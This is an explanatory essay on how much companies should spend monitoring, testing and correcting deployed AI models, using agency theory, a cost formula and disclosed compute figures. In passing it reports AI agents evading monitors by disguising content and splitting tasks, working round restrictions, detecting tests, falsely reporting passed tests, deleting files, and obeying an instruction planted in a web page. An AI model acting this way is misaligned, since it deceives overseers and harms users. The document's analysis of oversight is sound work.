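# How much to spend on checking and correcting deployed AI models

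## What is being paid for, and who decides

A deployed model is an AI model that the public or the developer's own staff use for real work. Companies that run these models monitor them, retest them from time to time and fix the faults they find. This takes computing power and staff time and causes delays, so a company has to decide how much of it to do. The usual method is to compare the cost of checking with the harm it prevents. That comparison requires facts about the model that perhaps nobody can observe, including what it is trying to achieve and what it gives up by obeying.

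A hypothetical company runs a coding agent (a model that writes and executes software by itself, over many steps) on a million tasks a day. Most tasks go well, but in a few the agent deletes files it should have kept, copies a password somewhere public, or reports that a program passed its tests when the tests never ran. The company must decide how many tasks to check, and whether to use a simple program that searches for forbidden commands, a second model that reads the agent's whole record, or an engineer. When it finds a fault, it must decide whether to undo that one task, narrow the agent's permissions, retrain the model or take it out of service. Checking nearly everything is possible, at least within one company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, leaves less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups.

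### Monitoring, evaluation and correction

Monitoring means examining what a deployed model does in real use, during the work or afterwards. Evaluation means testing a model on chosen tasks, before or after deployment. Correction is any change the developer makes after finding a fault: restricting access, rolling back to an earlier version, repairing, retraining or withdrawing the model. Usage in the field is looser. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts any measurement after deployment as monitoring, including tests. The narrower definition of monitoring is more useful for budgeting because the three activities use different resources.

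Monitoring starts with keeping records. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities and pulling credit histories. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the logs becomes impractical. A second AI system that reads the logs also needs computing power. The usual measure of this is monitoring overhead, the computing power used for monitoring as a percentage of that used by the system being monitored. The paper gives overhead figures only for a filter built by the developer Anthropic, which fell from 23% to about 1% after a redesign. A person must then review what the second system flags. At the bank, the reviewer must judge whether an agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of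 banking and the patience to work through alerts.

A monitor that must approve each action before it runs makes every user wait, while one that reads only finished work delays nobody. False alarms also make the model less useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to review it. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has been tuning it since to interrupt people less often.

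Evaluating a model takes computing power to run the tests and staff time to write and grade them, and it delays any release that has to wait for the results. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), testing an agent's behaviour over many steps costs so much more than testing single replies that most companies deploying agents cannot afford to do it reliably. The money buys better decisions, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists those that depend on test results: whether to approve a deployment, widen its scope, roll it back or give the model more autonomy. A test whose result could not change any such decision is worth very little, even if it is well designed.

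Correction varies most in cost. Rewriting a model's instructions is at the cheap end. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an OpenAI coding agent that disguised suspicious content and split a job into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. According to its report, OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this, and after it rewrote them such incidents became rarer but did not stop. Retraining takes far more computing power and staff time, and the retrained model needs a fresh evaluation. Withdrawing a model uses almost no computing power, but the company loses all the work the model would have done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats intervention as anything from fixing one output to redesigning the system, and as possible only when whoever intervenes understands enough to see that something is wrong and has enough control to change it.

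### Why testing before release does not replace checking afterwards

A company cannot find every fault in a model before release, for several reasons. If it were able to, it could spend its whole budget at that stage, when faults have not yet hurt anyone.

The most basic problem with testing is that nobody can list everything to test. Developers build agents to handle jobs without step-by-step instructions, so, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, there is no complete list of the sequences of actions an agent might take or the ways it might fail. Test conditions also differ from use. Rao and colleagues note that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, that controlled tests leave out the variety of real users, and that some models have detected that they were being tested. If a model can detect a test, its behavior there may be a poor guide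 to its behavior elsewhere.

OpenAI reports that it gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. OpenAI's existing evaluations, designed with shorter tasks in mind, had not caught the behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model further, and built a monitor that reads whole sequences of actions, because actions that each looked acceptable could add up to something no one would have approved. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because OpenAI is reporting on itself and the replays did not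 reproduce the original situations exactly. The account is better evidence that use revealed the faults and the tests for them came afterwards.

Test results also go out of date. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent through an evaluation programme and found that its performance changed even when no new release was recorded. A company that retests only when it ships a new version would have missed those changes. The scoring also shifted as reviewers changed, which hid a real improvement until the analysis adjusted for the shift.

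*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition rewards developers for releasing quickly, which discourages long testing. A company that shortens its tests leaves more faults for monitoring to find.

Early testing is still worth paying for, because a fault caught before release harms nobody. OpenAI's new evaluations were useful because they came from faults seen in use. The question is how to divide the budget between testing before release and checking models in use.

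### Coverage, recall and false alarms

Three numbers describe a monitor. Coverage is the share of the model's activity that the monitor examines. Recall is the share of faults in the examined activity that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Suppose that 100 of the coding company's million daily tasks contain a serious fault. The company has a second model read a random half of the tasks, so coverage is 50% and the model reads about 50 of the faulty ones. With recall of 80%, it flags 40 of those and misses 10. The other 50 are in the half it didn't read. The share of all faults caught is coverage times recall, 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

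The monitor also reads about 499,950 harmless tasks a day, and its 1% false-positive rate produces about 5,000 false alarms. Staff therefore face 5,040 flags a day, of which 40, or one in 126, are real. At five minutes a flag, reviewing them takes 420 hours, a full working day for more than fifty people.

| Change to the monitor | Faults caught per day | False alarms per day | Hours of review per day |
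|---|---|---|---|
| None (coverage 50%, recall 80%, false-positive rate 1%) | 40 | 5,000 | 420 |
| Coverage raised to 100% | 80 | 10,000 | 840 |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.1% | 40 | 500 | 45 |
| More sensitive setting: recall 90%, false-positive rate 3% | 45 | 15,000 | 1,254 |

When faults are this rare, the false-positive rate determines most of the staff cost. The more sensitive setting in the bottom row catches five more faults a day but triples the work. The company also cannot calculate recall from the flags alone, because they leave out the faults the monitor missed. It has to estimate recall another way, for instance by planting faults and counting how many the monitor finds.

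### Principals and agents

In economics, a principal is someone who hands a task to another party, the agent, and cannot fully see how it goes. Stephen Ross used these terms in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973). His examples were employer and employee, and the state and the governed. The word "agent" can confuse here, because in AI it means a model that takes actions, but the two meanings overlap. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the economic theory and the law of agency to these models.

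Two principal-agent relationships matter for checking deployed models. In the first, the developer is the principal and its model is the agent. The developer delegates coding tasks to the model and wants to know whether the model did them properly. In the second, the public, or a regulator on its behalf, is the principal and the developer is the agent. The public relies on the developer to run its models safely and wants to know whether the developer checks them as much as it should.

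In practice, the company decides how much checking takes place. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the risk of each use should determine what companies monitor, but that engineering budgets now do. NIST held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants told Rao and colleagues that no one will pay for monitoring unless customers want it, that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. These anonymous remarks are only weak evidence of how common the problems are, though they do show what practitioners complain about. They are also consistent with *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which finds that companies can generally meet their duty to update risk assessments under the European Union's AI Act through periodic reports. These reports may not give a regulator enough information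 to monitor an agent whose behaviour changes between them. The regulator relies largely on the company for information about the model, and the company has its own interests in deciding how much to disclose.

Principals can lack three kinds of knowledge, and each has a familiar example outside AI.

Hidden action is conduct that the principal does not see. Kolt notes that an employer often cannot tell whether an employee did a job well, because constant monitoring costs too much and performance measures can mislead. Even with closer monitoring, a company that hires an outside engineer may not know enough to judge whether the engineer followed the safety standards.

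A hidden objective is an aim that the principal cannot observe. For example, someone selling a house wants the highest price, but the estate agent they hire may want a quick commission. An agent with either aim might say "Take this offer", so the seller cannot tell from the advice alone which aim the agent has.

A hidden cost is the effort, money or forgone reward that compliance requires of an agent, when only the agent knows the amount. For example, a mechanic quotes a day's labour for a repair. The car's owner can check afterwards that the car runs, but not whether the job took a day or an hour.

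All three apply here. The coding company does not see what its model does in the half million tasks it leaves unread. In the tasks it does read, a model that aims to do the work properly can produce the same record as one that aims to get its work past the checker. The company also does not know how much speed or success the model loses by respecting a restriction. A regulator, likewise, may not know which tests the company ran, how heavily the company weighs market share against harm to outsiders, or how many weeks of delay a thorough evaluation would really cause. A hidden objective need not be sinister. Kolt stresses that the trouble with AI agents is often a lack of competence, whereas with human agents it is usually motive.

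### The argument in five premises

Under the cost-based argument, a company should keep adding checks as long as the next one prevents more expected harm than it costs. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over all outcomes. To apply this rule, the company needs figures, some of which it will not have measured. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for judging whether a business can rely on an AI agent at an acceptable cost, and is explicit about this limitation. If nobody has tested the human review meant to back up the agent, the method's user must assume how often it succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs, and the verdict holds only under those assumptions.

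Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The company can put a price on harm. It can say what a leaked password or a deleted database costs, including the part that falls on other people, in the same units as its spending on checks.

2. The company knows what spending on detection buys. It can say how many more faults it would catch if it doubled coverage or paid for a better monitor. In the example above this means knowing the recall and the number of faults, both of which the example simply assumed.

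3. Detection leads to correction. A flag prevents harm only if someone reads it in time, recognises the fault and has the power to do something about it.

4. The company knows the agent's objectives. A factory that inspects bolts can do without this premise, because bolts do not behave differently when an inspector is near. A model or a company might, and then the faults in the checked work are a poor guide to the faults in the rest. Only someone who knows what the agent is after can predict how it will respond to being checked.

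5. The company knows the agent's costs. To make compliance the better choice for an agent, through a reward, a penalty or a higher chance of discovery, the principal has to know how much the agent gives up by complying. In the relationship between regulator and developer the regulator needs this knowledge, and the developer is the one who has it.

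## Setting a budget by expected harm

Economists studied the costs of imperfect delegation, which they call agency costs, long before anyone delegated work to an AI model. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) examined managers (the agents) who run a company on behalf of its shareholders (the principals), and divided agency costs into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee its good conduct, or to compensate the principal if it falls short. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

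The coding company's monitoring costs are the second model that reads the agent's work and the engineers who review its flags. Its residual loss is the deleted files and leaked passwords that these checks don't prevent. Bonding is harder to identify, because a model has no money of its own to spend. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, count the limits built into an agent as its bond, such as a cap on the size of the orders it may place. They also argue that residual loss arises even if the model has no interests of its own. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. A developer can bond itself to the public in the ordinary way, by paying an outside auditor to vouch for its tests and reassure people who cannot see inside the company. Jensen and Meckling give the same explanation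 for why managers hire independent auditors.

More monitoring usually reduces residual loss, but Jensen and Meckling hold that it is generally impossible to ensure, at zero cost, that an agent decides as the principal would wish. A company that insisted on zero faults would have to stop delegating or keep buying checks that cost more than the damage they prevented. Its reviewers' time is also limited. As *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out, a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less capacity for a fragile one. The sensible aim is therefore to minimize the total of all three costs, which means knowingly letting some faults through.

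### Deriving the budget

Let m be the company's yearly spending on monitoring, including computing power, staff time and the cost of delay. Let λ be the number of serious incidents a year and H the harm each one does if nobody intervenes. Let d(m) be the probability that the company detects an incident in time to act, and r the share of the harm that correction prevents.

A check can find a fault too late to prevent the harm. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. The review finds the fault, but the company has already paid for all forty.

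With no monitoring, expected harm is λH a year. With monitoring, each incident has a probability d(m) of losing a share r of its harm, so the total yearly cost is

C(m) = m + λH(1 − r·d(m))

The product λHr is the preventable harm, the amount that perfect detection would save. To go further, the company needs a shape for d(m). A convenient one with diminishing returns is

d(m) = 1 − exp(−m/k)

where k measures how expensive detection is. If k is $1m, the first million dollars catches 63% of incidents, the second catches 63% of the rest (86% in all), and the third brings the total to 95%.

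Total cost is lowest where one more dollar of monitoring prevents exactly one dollar of harm, which is where λHr·d′(m) = 1. The slope d′(m) is exp(−m/k)/k, so at the optimum exp(−m/k) = k/(λHr), and

m* = k·ln(λHr/k)

If λHr is below k, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm, and the best budget is zero.

Suppose the company expects ten incidents a year at $2m each, correction averts 60% of the harm, and k is $1m. Preventable harm is 10 × $2m × 0.6, or $12m. The best budget is $1m × ln 12, or about $2.5m. With that budget, the company detects about 92% of incidents and still suffers about $9m of harm.

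| Yearly spending | Incidents detected in time | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $20.0m | $20.0m |
| $1m | 63% | $12.4m | $13.4m |
| $2m | 86% | $9.6m | $11.6m |
| $2.5m | 92% | $9.0m | $11.5m |
| $3m | 95% | $8.6m | $11.6m |
| $5m | 99% | $8.1m | $13.1m |

The total hardly changes for budgets between $2m and $3m, so the company does not need to find the exact optimum. Of the $9m of harm that remains at the optimum, only $1m comes from missed incidents. The other $8m is harm that correction fails to avert after the company has found the fault, and more monitoring will not reduce it.

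If r halves to 0.3, the best budget falls to about $1.8m and remaining harm rises to $15m. A company that can do little about the faults it finds gains less from finding them, so it should spend less on monitoring. It may do better to spend the money on improving correction.

Gordon and Loeb (2002) reached the same condition in computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, they asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. They studied two families of curves, and for one of them the optimum is the formula above, with the expected loss from a breach in place of λHr. For both families, they proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss. This is easy to check for the exponential curve, where the budget as a share of preventable harm is ln(u)/u, with u = λHr/k. That share peaks at 1/e when u = e, and is 21% in the example.

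Maryland Smith Research (2026) presents the 37% figure as a benchmark for executives. Darapaneni and colleagues apply it to AI agents and regard a budget above about a third of expected harm as over-insurance. This ceiling is doubtful for monitoring because Gordon and Loeb assume in their proof that new protection has no fixed costs. Suppose the only available monitor costs $10m and detects everything. If the preventable harm is $12m, the monitor is worth buying even though it costs 83% of that harm. Building and training a new monitor involves fixed costs of this kind.

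### When other people bear the harm

The example so far assumes the company counts all $20m of expected harm. If it bears only a quarter, because the rest falls on customers and strangers, the preventable harm it counts drops from $12m to $3m, and its best budget drops to about $1.1m. It then detects 67% of incidents, and total harm rises from $9m to $12m. Compared with the $2.5m budget, the company saves $1.4m on monitoring and bears $0.75m more harm, which leaves it about $0.6m better off and everyone else $2.25m worse off.

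In general, a developer that bears a share s of the harm spends k·ln(1/s) less than it should, provided it spends anything. This gap depends on the share of the harm the developer bears and how expensive detection is, but not on the size of the harm.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) found the same gap in retraining. Collecting fresh data and retraining a model may be worthwhile for society but cost the firm more than it gains. The paper, written while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, argued for legal liability as the main instrument. In the formula, full liability raises s to 1 and the budget to $2.5m. A court still has to put a value on the harm, but no regulator has to know λ or k, because the developer has its own reasons to find them out.

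Liability works only if someone can trace the harm. Darapaneni and colleagues list five contributors in the case of the misled purchasing agent: the supplier's page, the retrieval system that admitted it, the model that followed it, the authority to place orders, and the slow review. A court would need records of each step to apportion the blame. The developer also has to be able to pay, which becomes harder as the harm grows.

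### Rare, very large and irreversible harm

A 1% chance each year of a single $2bn disaster has the same expected harm as the ten incidents, $20m, so the formula gives the same $2.5m budget. But a company worth $400m cannot lose more than $400m. It counts only 0.01 × $400m × 0.6, or $2.4m, as preventable harm to itself, and spends about $0.9m. Possible bankruptcy therefore lowers its budget, just as harm to outsiders does.

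Few people treat a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a steady loss with the same average. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that does, so they exclude catastrophic losses from their model. They note that a more cautious firm would spend more. In *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, Carfora and Orlando conclude that maximising expected net benefit is not enough for a sound decision and that firms should also look at worst cases.

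Some economists do apply expected harm to the largest risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how much of its income a society should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10m, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. In Jones's model, risk falls exponentially with spending, like the undetected share in the formula above, down to a floor that no spending can remove. His baseline is a 1% risk over ten years, half of it removable. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best policy can be to spend nothing.

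Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of his scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. His percentages are for a whole economy, so they are little help in setting one company's monitoring budget. His inputs are more useful. He took the value of a life from established government practice, but he had no such figure for the effectiveness of spending. In his simulations, he let the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate range from 0 to 99%.

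Some harm is irreversible. A company can change a password that an agent leaks, but if the agent destroys the only copy of a customer's data, r is zero for any detection after the event. For that kind of fault, monitoring finished work can only help prevent the next one, so the money has to go to checks that hold an action before it runs.

Irreversibility is also a reason to wait. Jones summarises a 2024 result by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be optimal if its harm cannot be undone. A company that delays a risky permission for six months can still grant it later, with more evidence, but it cannot undo a disaster caused by granting it too early. The formula covers a single year and leaves out the value of keeping that choice open.

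### Estimating the curve from a few incidents

Everything above assumes that the company knows k. Suppose it spent $1m on monitoring last year and caught six of ten known incidents. Its best estimate of k would be about $1.1m, but ten incidents are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 26% to 88%, so k could be anywhere between $0.5m and $3.3m, and the best budget anywhere between $1.5m and $4.3m. The true detection rate is probably below 60%, because the ten known incidents exclude any that nobody noticed.

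Another year or two of records will narrow the range for common faults but not for disasters. Three years without a disaster rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. The company's own records are therefore consistent with both one disaster in ten thousand years and one a year. If a disaster would cost $500m, with r and k as before, the lower rate implies a budget of zero and the higher rate implies $5.7m.

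Srivastava and Sah (2026) run into this problem in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They write expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that it turns into harm, times the average severity. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose new software reactivated old code in August 2012 and lost $440m in 45 minutes, nearly all the firm's capital. They assume a maximum exposure of $500m and a 90% chance that a failure would turn into harm, then work backwards from the $440m loss to a 98% chance of failure per deployment. On that basis, better oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74m, and better testing to $45m.

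The 98% is not a safe inference, because it treats what happened on one day as the average of what could have happened. A firm that fails once in a hundred deployments looks, on the day it fails, just like a firm that nearly always fails. The better oversight saves about $367m per deployment if the chance of failure is 98%, but only $3.75m if it is 1%. Srivastava and Sah estimate that such oversight costs $1m to $5m a year, so for a firm with one such deployment a year, the spending is clearly justified at 98% but doubtful at 1%. They do say that using their framework in practice requires real estimates of these quantities.

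An unmeasured number can reverse a decision about whether to review an AI agent's actions. Darapaneni and colleagues model what share of those actions a company should review. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of a review, and errors do not spread, the company should review nothing, because each review costs more than the harm it prevents. With the same harm and review cost, but with β (the extent to which unreviewed errors feed further errors) at 1.5, it should review about 92% of actions. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters.

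Companies can borrow figures from published tests, but the test conditions may not match their own. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reviewed studies of how AI systems improve with more resources and found three recurring mismatches. Some studies count a question as solved if any of a hundred answers is right, although a user receives only one. Some let the system use an answer key it won't have in real use, and some leave out part of the cost. A published result for a monitor could mislead in the same ways, such as by counting a fault as caught even though reviewers would never have reached its flag among thousands of others, or by reporting computing costs without the reviewers' wages.

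### Fixed standards and the price they imply

Given this uncertainty, a regulator might instead set a minimum, such as a requirement to detect 80% of serious incidents in time. A minimum makes it harder for a company to justify a small budget with favourable estimates. It can also protect people whose losses the company would otherwise leave out of its calculation. For disasters, the formula can give anything from nothing to several million dollars, so a company's own calculation hardly limits its choice of budget.

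The usual reply is that a standard also implies a price. Srivastava and Sah describe how a policy can either minimise cost for a given tolerance of risk or minimise losses for a given budget. Both approaches lead to the same set of efficient policies, so choosing a tolerance amounts to choosing how much to pay for the last bit of safety. In the example, a requirement to detect 99% of incidents costs $1m × ln 100, or $4.6m. A company that counted all the harm would choose that budget only if each incident cost $16.7m, but in the example each costs $2m. Economists call such an implied value a shadow price. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the idea to laws that require human review of certain decisions whatever the cost. The shadow price there is the saving the company gives up by complying.

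I take the reply to be right about the arithmetic but weaker than it looks as an objection.

The table compares three rules by their total cost to everyone, first with detection as cheap as in the example and then with k at $3m.

| Rule | Total cost if k = $1m | Total cost if k = $3m |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears a quarter of the harm and sets its own budget | $13.1m | $20.0m |
| Minimum of 80% detection | $12.0m | $15.2m |
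| Minimum of 99% detection | $12.7m | $21.9m |
| Best possible budget, counting all harm | $11.5m | $15.2m |

The 80% minimum beats the developer's own budget in both columns, although nobody derived it from the formula. The 99% minimum also beats the developer's budget where detection is cheap, but where detection is expensive it costs more than having no monitoring. The figures are invented, but they show that a rough minimum can do better than a careful calculation by a company that ignores most of the harm, and that whether a very strict minimum helps depends on k.

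A standard must also require something that reduces harm and that outsiders can verify. Kretschmer and colleagues doubted that the AI Act's human oversight rule would do much against rare faults, because people can review only samples. A reviewer who reads a random thousand of the coding company's million daily tasks has about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the hundred faulty ones. Regulators can't easily confirm a monitor's detection rate. They can confirm its coverage more easily, but a monitor can check every task and still miss most faults. Kretschmer and colleagues also warned that a rule requiring perfect data could discourage firms from investing in AI systems at all.

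Setting a moderate minimum budget, then using a cost comparison to decide whether further monitoring is worth buying, avoids the worst results in the table. The minimum limits how much harm to outsiders a company can ignore.

### What a test is worth

A company can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to pay for information. Emadi traces the principle to Russell and Wefald, who in 1991 treated computation as an action whose expected benefit must justify the resources it uses. A test's benefit comes from the decisions it changes.

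Suppose the coding company is deciding whether to let its agent write to customers' databases. This would earn $3m a year, but the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden fault that would do $20m of damage over the year. Without a test, the company would grant the permission, because the expected gain is $3m − 0.1 × $20m = $1m.

An available test flags 70% of faulty agents and 10% of sound ones. A flag raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 44%, and the company would then refuse the permission. A pass lowers the probability to 3.6%, and the company would then grant the permission. The agent passes 84% of the time, so the expected gain with the test is 0.84 × ($3m − 0.036 × $20m), about $1.9m. It is therefore worth paying up to $0.9m for the test, including the cost of any delay. A perfect test would be worth $1.7m.

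If the fault would do only $4m of damage, the test is worth nothing, even though it is as accurate as before. The permission still has an expected gain of $1.25m after a flag, so the company grants it whatever the result. The test is also worth nothing if the damage is $20m but the company initially puts the chance of a fault at 60%. Even after a pass, the chance of a fault is one in three, so the company refuses the permission either way.

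The same method works for uncertainty about the detection curve. If k is equally likely to be $0.5m or $3m, and the other figures are as in the original example, the best single budget is about $2.4m, for an expected total cost of $13.1m. If the company learned k first, it would spend $1.6m if k were $0.5m and $4.2m if k were $3m, and the expected total would fall to $12.6m. A trial that revealed k, using planted faults at different levels of spending, would therefore be worth up to about $0.5m in the first year.

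## What developers spend and what they disclose

To compare a developer's real budget with the formula, an outsider would need to know how much the developer spends on monitoring and what share of faults that spending catches. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead published percentages of computing power, each calculated from a different total, and descriptions of how much of their models' work the monitors cover.

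### Percentages with different denominators

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, whether for a customer or inside the company. The share varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, so it may be much higher or lower than 20% for a particular job.

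OpenAI requires this monitoring when a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). In August 2026 it extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, uses tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the cost comes from internal research and OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. The company did not disclose what share of its total computing power it monitors.

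Without that share, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a total from the 20%. If a company monitors 30% of its inference, and monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used for that part, the overhead is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of its inference. The table shows a hypothetical developer that uses 1,000 units of computing power a month before monitoring, half for inference and half for other work, such as updating models during training.

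| | Monitors 30% of inference | Monitors all inference |
|---|---|---|
| Inference monitored | 150 units | 500 units |
| Computing power used by the monitor | 30 units | 100 units |
| As a share of monitored inference | 20% | 20% |
| As a share of all inference | 6% | 20% |
| As a share of all computing power before monitoring | 3% | 10% |

The developer could truthfully report an overhead of 20% in either column, although monitoring costs more than three times as much in the second. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mistakenly treats OpenAI's figure as a fifth of a computing cluster. Even a cluster that ran only monitored inference would devote just a sixth of its capacity to monitoring, because each 100 units of work would add 20 for the monitor, making 120 in total. The share is smaller in reinforcement learning, since updating the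 model also takes computing power.

Anthropic's best-known figures measure the share of its research computing power that goes to safety work, not what it spends on checking and correcting deployed models. They come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026 and which also covers how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took around 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls both figures conservative estimates, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

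If the first total includes AI-driven research, the two percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the research computing power that week, because its safety work cannot exceed all the safety work in the total. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research was 4%.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same 6% to 12% as going to "safety monitoring", which is probably too narrow. Anthropic measures its oversight of agents separately from its allocation of computing power. It also warned that computing power is an imperfect guide to a lab's commitment, because safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. That warning makes most sense if the figures include research, such as work on how to train a more honest model.

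Comparing Anthropic's 6% with OpenAI's 20% therefore doesn't show which company spends more on monitoring. If Anthropic counts running its monitors as safety work, monitoring takes at most 6% of its research computing power. If it counts them elsewhere, the 6% doesn't include monitoring.

An earlier 20% figure from OpenAI used yet another denominator. In July 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

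Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, safety's share of its computing power would have fallen as the company grew, because the pledge was a share of the computing power it had in 2023. Such a fall can be quick. Anthropic's accounts show that its bill for computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33bn in the first half of 2025 to $8.95bn in the first half of 2026, so a fifth of the first bill is only about 5% of the second.

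### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Those two bills come from the documents that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The documents give dollar amounts, which the percentages do not. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyzes the figures for the first half of 2026.

| Use of computing power, first half of 2026 | Amount | Share of total |
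|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.38bn | 27% at most |
| Free access to Claude, Anthropic's model | $0.64bn at most (estimate) | 7% at most |
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93bn at least (estimate) | 66% at least |
| Total | $8.95bn | 100% |

The total fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

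These figures put Anthropic's spending on computing power for safety at roughly $360m for the half-year (6% of $5.93bn). That is 4% of its computing bill and a little over 2% of its revenue. The estimate is rough because the sample week fell just after the half-year and may not have been typical. The outlet's category of training, research and internal use may also be wider than what Anthropic counts as AI research and development. The estimate can't be used as m, the monitoring budget in the formula, because it covers safety work of every kind.

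Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. About 80 of the draft's 261 pages of main text dealt with risks, compared with 48 on the business. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The draft did not disclose how much of these resources each receives.

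The public filing provides little of the missing information. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic treats computing power as a single resource shared by all its work and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. The split matters legally as well as financially because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A spending figure would not settle whether it balances these well, but it would give stockholders and regulators a basis for debating the question.

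The filing also suggests that the price of computing power can understate what monitoring costs. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If a monitor took capacity away from paying customers and Anthropic could not replace that capacity, each dollar spent on monitoring would cost several dollars in lost sales. But the company also buys extra capacity at short notice, and when it can do so, monitoring costs only the higher price per unit that it pays for that capacity.

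The difference between the computing bill and the full cost affects how much monitoring is worth buying. In the example from the previous section, the best budget detected 92% of incidents when k, the measure of how expensive detection is, was $1m. If every dollar of monitoring actually cost the company $3, k would be $3m and the best budget would detect 75%. A regulator that saw only the computing bill would conclude that the company was monitoring too little. The company could reply that its true costs were higher, and the regulator would have trouble checking.

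None of the published percentages include staff time or delay. OpenAI reports that tighter security for its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either. At Anthropic, about 50 cases a week from the agents' records reach a human reviewer. Five full-time people could review them all even if each case took four hours, whereas the hypothetical coding company needed more than fifty people to read its flags. Anthropic needs so few reviewers because automated systems sort the cases first, so its main expense is probably computing power and the engineers who build and maintain those systems.

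### Filters against misuse

The filters that developers run on customers' traffic offer the clearest evidence that monitoring can become cheaper. These filters read users' requests and the model's answers, and block exchanges that would help someone do serious harm, such as making a weapon. Srikumar and Nguyen put the overhead of Anthropic's filter at 23% of the inference it protects before its redesign and about 1% afterwards. In the new design, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, a light check reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive check.

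A filter with a 23% overhead would add $460m to a $2bn bill for serving customers, which is somewhat less than Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026. A filter with a 1% overhead would add $20m. A developer might well hesitate to put the more expensive filter on every product, but could afford to run the cheaper one almost anywhere.

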